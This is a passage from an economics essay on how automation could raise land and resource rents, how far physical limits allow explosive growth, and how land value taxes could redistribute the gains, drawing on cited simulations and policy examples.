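In a Cobb-Douglas economy, the returns to scale on reproducible factors are one minus the rent share. A threshold of 0.68 therefore corresponds to a rent share of 32%, far above the 3% or 5% that goes to natural resources now. Eden and Kuruc, using the same research on ideas, found that resource scarcity would outweigh the benefit of more inventors only if the resource share rose about tenfold, to around 30%, which they thought unlikely. If resources halved relative to other inputs, σ would have to be about 0.2 for the share to rise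 that far.

They limited this conclusion to human populations close to those of the past. In an automated economy, machines could multiply far more than people ever have. If other inputs grew a thousandfold while resources stayed fixed, the rent share would rise from 3% to 30% at a σ of about 0.7, which is not an extreme value. A low rent share today is therefore good evidence only that growth could accelerate at first.

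Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how far physical limits would let land and energy use grow. People have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so the built area could expand 67-fold, which they round to roughly 100-fold. They also compared 44,000 terawatts of sunlight with 40 terawatts of human energy use and concluded that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold.

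Both energy figures need correcting. The world now uses about 600 exajoules a year, which is 19 terawatts. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre to a disc as wide as the Earth, or about 174,000 terawatts, which is about 9,000 times as much. But only about half of that sunlight reaches the surface, 29% of the surface is land, and a typical solar panel turns about a fifth of the light into electricity. Panels on all the world's land would therefore supply about 5,000 terawatts, or 260 times current energy use, and panels on a tenth of it would supply 26 times current use.

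The next table shows how long growth could continue if land and energy use rose in proportion to output.

| Limit | Room for expansion | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building on all habitable land | 67-fold | 142 | 16 |
| Solar energy, Erdil and Besiroglu's figures | 1,100-fold | 237 | 27 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 9,000-fold | 308 | 35 |
| Solar panels on all land | 260-fold | 188 | 21 |
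| Solar panels on a tenth of land | 26-fold | 110 | 12 |

Growth could be explosive for a decade or two before it reached these limits. Errors in the energy figures hardly affect this conclusion, because at 30% growth a year, the economy would reach a limit ten times higher only about nine years later. More efficient use of land and energy would extend the period of explosive growth, as would nuclear power or solar panels at sea and in space.

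Erdil and Besiroglu judged it unlikely that such limits would prevent explosive growth. Economic growth has accelerated about 30-fold since early farming, and they counted one new bottleneck over that time, the slow growth of population. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They lowered this estimate because measured returns to scale on labour and capital are well above 0.68, and because a rapid increase in AI workers could raise growth for a time even if returns were lower. One bottleneck is very little to base a probability on, but the physical estimates support their conclusion, which requires only that growth exceed 30% a year at some point.

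Rents can rise long before land runs out. In Ricardo's example, rent appears as soon as farmers start on the second grade of land, however much of the third grade remains. The habitable land that people have not built on includes farms, forests and places far from any port or power line. As solar farms and factories spread to worse sites, the owners of better sites could charge for the difference. The hundredfold estimate is therefore of little use for predicting when landowners would start to gain.

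### Temporary and legal scarcity

In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce and raised the prices of phones and computers. The chipmakers' extra profit is a quasi-rent, which new factories should reduce once they open. Chips also lose value quickly. Trammell cites an estimate that AI processors depreciate by 30% a year, which would leave one with about a sixth of its value after five years.

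A quasi-rent can still last a long time if demand keeps growing faster than factories can increase supply. Song compared two cases in which the stock of computers is fixed. In one, computers are one input among several, and people want a fixed amount of output. As technology improves, producers need less of the other inputs to make that output, so each computer becomes less valuable and the total rent on computers falls from 64 to almost zero. In the other, the computers cap output below what people want, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. Chip owners could therefore collect large incomes throughout a period of explosive growth, but only while capacity remained the limit.

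Building restrictions create a third kind of scarcity. If a city bans tall buildings, landlords can charge more for existing homes, even though builders could add floors at modest cost. The 7.5-fold rise in land prices that Knoll and colleagues calculated does not separate this effect from a natural shortage of good sites. Comparing the price of a flat with the cost of adding one more floor to a building can help distinguish the two. Where the price is far higher, part of what buyers pay for land is the value of permission to build, which a change in the law could reduce. Even as rents across the city fall, a plot whose owner gains permission for a tower may become more valuable because it can hold more flats.

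## Taxing rent to share the gains

If automation raises rents, a government could tax them and share out the money. Most taxes discourage what they fall on. People work less if the government taxes wages, and build fewer machines if it taxes machines. But a land value tax, a recurring tax on the value of land without its buildings, doesn't reduce the amount of land.

Landlords cannot pass the tax on to tenants, because tenants compete for the same sites as before and will pay no more for them. The tax does not raise food prices either, since in Ricardo's account rent does not determine the price of corn.

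The tax does reduce the price of land. Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus*, add a yearly tax at rate τ to the earlier formula for land prices:

price = rent/(r + τ − g)

The earlier site earns 10 a year and costs 333 when the required return, r, is 5% and rent grows by 2% a year. A yearly tax of 3% of the site's price lowers that price to 167 and takes 5, or half the rent. A new buyer still earns 5%, because the remaining rent is 3% of the price and the land gains 2% a year in value. The whole loss falls on whoever owned the site when the government announced the tax.

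This works only if the tax does not depend on what the owner does. Assessors therefore have to value a site at its most profitable permitted use, so that an empty plot in a city centre is taxed as much as an identical plot with a tower on it. Valuation mistakes make the tax unfair but do not discourage building as long as the tax stays below the rent.

George's single tax follows from this reasoning. If a tax on rent does no damage and taxes on work, buildings and trade do, governments should rely on the first and abolish the others. George also argued on moral grounds that people are entitled to what they make, and that nobody made the land. Owners would keep their titles, their buildings and a small part of the rent. Without that part, the land would be worth nothing to them and they might abandon it.

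### Compensating workers

Korinek and Stiglitz applied the same idea to machines that replace workers. In their Observation 4, they state that such machines can benefit some people and harm nobody (a Pareto improvement) as long as governments can tax rents without distorting the economy.

In the earlier example, adding one machine worker cost the 100 human workers £2,500 in total, which went to the owners of the other input. If that input is land, the government can tax the landowners' extra £2,500 and give it to the workers. Both groups are then as well off as before, and the machine's owner has about £5,000 of new income. With many machines, landowners gain more than workers lose, because each machine earns its owner only what the last one adds to output, and the earlier ones add more. The tax could then leave workers better off than before.

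This supports a more limited tax than George's. Taxing away all rent would make landowners poorer than before automation, so it would not be a Pareto improvement, but taxing only part of the increase in rent could be one.

Observation 4 also assumes that governments can measure rent. Korinek and Stiglitz raised this problem for windfalls on capital, which a government can tax harmlessly only if it can distinguish existing equipment from new equipment that a tax would discourage. They left the politics largely to others, but warned that increasingly rich innovators might use their influence to resist redistribution.

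### When wages and consumption shrink as tax bases

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divided the transition into two stages. In the first, human work loses importance but people still do most of the consuming. If α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to their pay, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

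(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, this is 50% of output when capital receives a third of income, but only 5% when capital receives 95%.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace most of the lost revenue with taxes on consumption. These also fall on rent, because landowners pay them when they spend their income. A consumption tax of 25% takes the same fraction of rent as a direct tax of 20%. A separate rent tax is therefore most useful where evasion, or people making things at home, limits how high the consumption tax can be set.

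In the second stage, AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for their own purposes, and a tax on human consumption doesn't reach those resources. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest model, and tax any identifiable rents at close to 100%. A land tax seems well suited to this stage, because the amount owed doesn't depend on whether the owner is a person or a machine, or on whether the owner spends or reinvests the income.

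### The ceiling on revenue

Trammell and Patel agree that taxing natural resources neither slows growth nor drives capital abroad. Their main objection is that it raises too little. If rent is 5% of income, taxing all of it would replace a fifth of current US taxes, which are about 25% of GDP. If rent rose to 34% of income, as it does when σ is 0.5 and other inputs grow tenfold, taxing all of it would more than replace current US taxes.

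These percentages understate what people could receive, because an automated economy would also be larger. The next table applies the earlier production functions to a country whose land is fixed, with present income set to 100.

| Growth in other inputs | Total income | Rent share | Most a rent tax could raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 10-fold, σ = 2 | 933 | 1.6% | 15 |
| 10-fold, σ = 1 | 891 | 5% | 45 |
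| 10-fold, σ = 0.5 | 690 | 34% | 238 |

If σ is 1 and the population stays the same, the government could pay everyone 45% of today's average income. That could prevent a good deal of poverty, although housing might cost more by then. It would do little about inequality, because the other 95% of income would go mostly to the owners of machines.

Trammell and Patel want to limit inequality, so they prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They also want to spread ownership and the power that comes with it. They admit that the tax would do more damage than it does today, because growth in an automated economy depends on saving. Investors could also shift capital to lower-tax countries more easily. Suppose an investor with equal holdings in two countries sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, the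 holdings there take more than eight years to reach twice those in the other country, but if capital earns 100%, they take less than one. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax needs international agreement, which they expect to be hard to get.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, are more favourable to land and energy taxes. Data centres and factories need land, and their owners cannot move it abroad. Energy taxes are easy to collect because meters already record electricity use. But the supply of electricity is not fixed, so an energy tax is not a tax on rent, and it discourages investment in solar panels and power stations. The tax may still be worthwhile where generation causes pollution.

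Even so, Growiec and colleagues rate land and energy taxes as weaker or less reliable than capital taxes at reducing inequality. This ranking is poor evidence against a land tax, because their formal model contains no land or energy. It assumes that computers and robots become the bottleneck and that all income eventually goes to their owners. If land became the bottleneck instead, the ranking could reverse. A government could also levy both taxes, and Trammell and Patel themselves see good reasons to tax natural resources more heavily than capital.

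### A simulated land tax in the United States

Kumhof and colleagues used a growth model fitted to 2015 US data to simulate a large land tax. In their main case, the yearly tax on land values rises from 0.55% to 5.55% over 20 years. The government uses the money to cut income taxes, mainly on capital, and keeps its budget balanced. The table compares the long-run results with those of three other reforms.

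| Reform | Change in output | Change in land price | Land's share of tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.55% land tax, mainly cutting taxes on capital | +14.8% | −38% | 38% |
| 5.55% land tax, cutting income and consumption taxes in proportion | +11.1% | −45% | 36% |
| Wealth tax on land and capital raising the same revenue | +6.9% | −17% | 27% |
| 20% land tax plus a consumption tax, with no income taxes | +26.0% | −74% | 55% |

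The wealth tax achieves less than half the gain of the main reform because it also discourages investment. The gain depends heavily on how much more people work when they keep more of their pay. Across the range of responses that Kumhof and colleagues tested, the main reform raises output by 9.9% to 20.8%. Full automation would remove the benefit of people working more, since extra human work would hardly affect output, but sparing capital from tax would matter even more.

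In a version with separate groups, workers eventually consume 25% more and capitalists 23% more. Landlords, who make up 7.5% of the population, consume almost 15% less after 20 years, though the loss later shrinks to under 4%. The reform is therefore not a Pareto improvement unless the winners compensate landlords.

The main reform raises roughly 8% of GDP from land. This is more than the 5% that natural resources earn worldwide, because the reform taxes a broader category of land that includes city sites. US land income was about 10% of GDP in 2015 by the model's figures, excluding gains in land prices. Cutting other taxes then raises rents, because firms and households have more money to bid for sites. A tax on land value also collects more from sites whose rents are expected to grow faster. With a 3% tax and a required return of 5%, the annual tax on a site earning 10 a year is 5 if its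 rent grows by 2% a year and 6 if it grows by 3%.

The estimate of the tax base may still be too high. Kumhof and colleagues counted all private wealth other than produced capital as land, which came to $45.5 trillion, or 51% of the total. That figure includes stock-market value that comes from monopoly profits. They cite another estimate, made directly from property data, that put US land at $23 trillion in 2009. Reducing land's share of assets to 40% lowers the output gain only slightly, to 13.4%, but a smaller base matters more for revenue. Trammell adds that if automation made it easy for people and firms to move, the ceiling would fall back towards 5%.

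### Valuation, recent buyers and mineral discovery

Trammell and Patel point out that buyers pay one price for a field and its irrigation system, which makes the land hard to value separately. Assessors often subtract the cost of the buildings from the price of the property, but this can reward bad use of land. Suppose a cleared site would sell for $100,000, and its owner puts up an unsuitable building that also costs $100,000. If the property then sells for $150,000, the assessor values the land at only $50,000, which cuts the owner's tax. Kumhof and colleagues recommend valuing the site first, using sales of nearby vacant plots, and treating the rest of the property's price as the building's value. They cite a survey in which 220 of 226 US local tax authorities already valued land and buildings separately. The main difficulty is that few vacant plots sell in built-up areas, so assessors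 need statistical models to estimate the missing land values.

Losses to recent buyers are harder to deal with. Someone who paid 333 for the site in the earlier example loses 167 when the government announces a 3% tax, despite never having collected the earlier rents. Phasing the tax in reduces the loss, but prices start to fall as soon as buyers expect the tax. Kumhof and colleagues reply that most owners would gain more from lower taxes elsewhere. In their model, an investor loses overall only if at least 86% of the investment is in land. They would compensate only net losses.

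Compensating owners in full would leave no revenue to share, because the owner's loss of 167 equals the present value of all the tax the government will ever collect on the site. Taxing only future increases in rent would be gentler on people who bought before anyone expected those increases. That is a reason to announce the tax early, before buyers start paying for the rents they expect AGI to bring.

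The objection to taxing mineral rents is that the supply of minerals is not really fixed. Korinek and Lockwood note that investment may uncover new deposits of rare earths, and nobody will pay to explore if the government takes everything they find. Kumhof and colleagues favour a prize for the discoverer and a heavy tax on the deposit afterwards. This could work if the prize were large enough to cover the many searches that find nothing. Similarly, taxing the rent from a temporary shortage of computer chips could discourage investment in the new factories that would end it.

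### Resistance and current practice

Landowners have defeated such taxes before. Britain's 1909 budget proposed a 20% tax on increases in land value, payable when land changed hands. The House of Lords, which landowners dominated, resisted it and set off a constitutional crisis. The tax became law in 1910, but the government abandoned it in 1920, before it had finished valuing the country's land. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier after automation, as long as democracy lasts, because people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Kumhof and colleagues propose winning support by pairing the land tax with visible cuts in other taxes. Under full automation most people would have little taxable income, so they would need a payment instead.

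Some governments are now moving towards land taxes. Since 2025, the German state of Baden-Württemberg has charged property tax on the value of the land alone, with a discount for housing. In April 2026, Virginia and Kentucky passed laws that permit land value taxes without imposing them. Some Pennsylvania towns have long taxed land at a higher rate than buildings. Kumhof and colleagues cite a study of Pennsylvania by Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, which found that a gap of one percentage point between the two rates raised construction by 16.8% a year.

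The evidence on revenue is less encouraging. Danish municipalities tax land at an average of 2.7%, about half the rate in the main US simulation. But the tax supplies just under 3% of Denmark's tax revenue, compared with 38% in the simulation. Since Danish taxes are a little under half of GDP, the land tax raises less than 1.5% of GDP, which implies that the taxed land is worth only about half of GDP. The simulation starts with land worth 250% of GDP. Exemptions and out-of-date valuations may explain part of the gap. A government that wanted to fund itself from land rent would have to end the exemptions and update the valuations.
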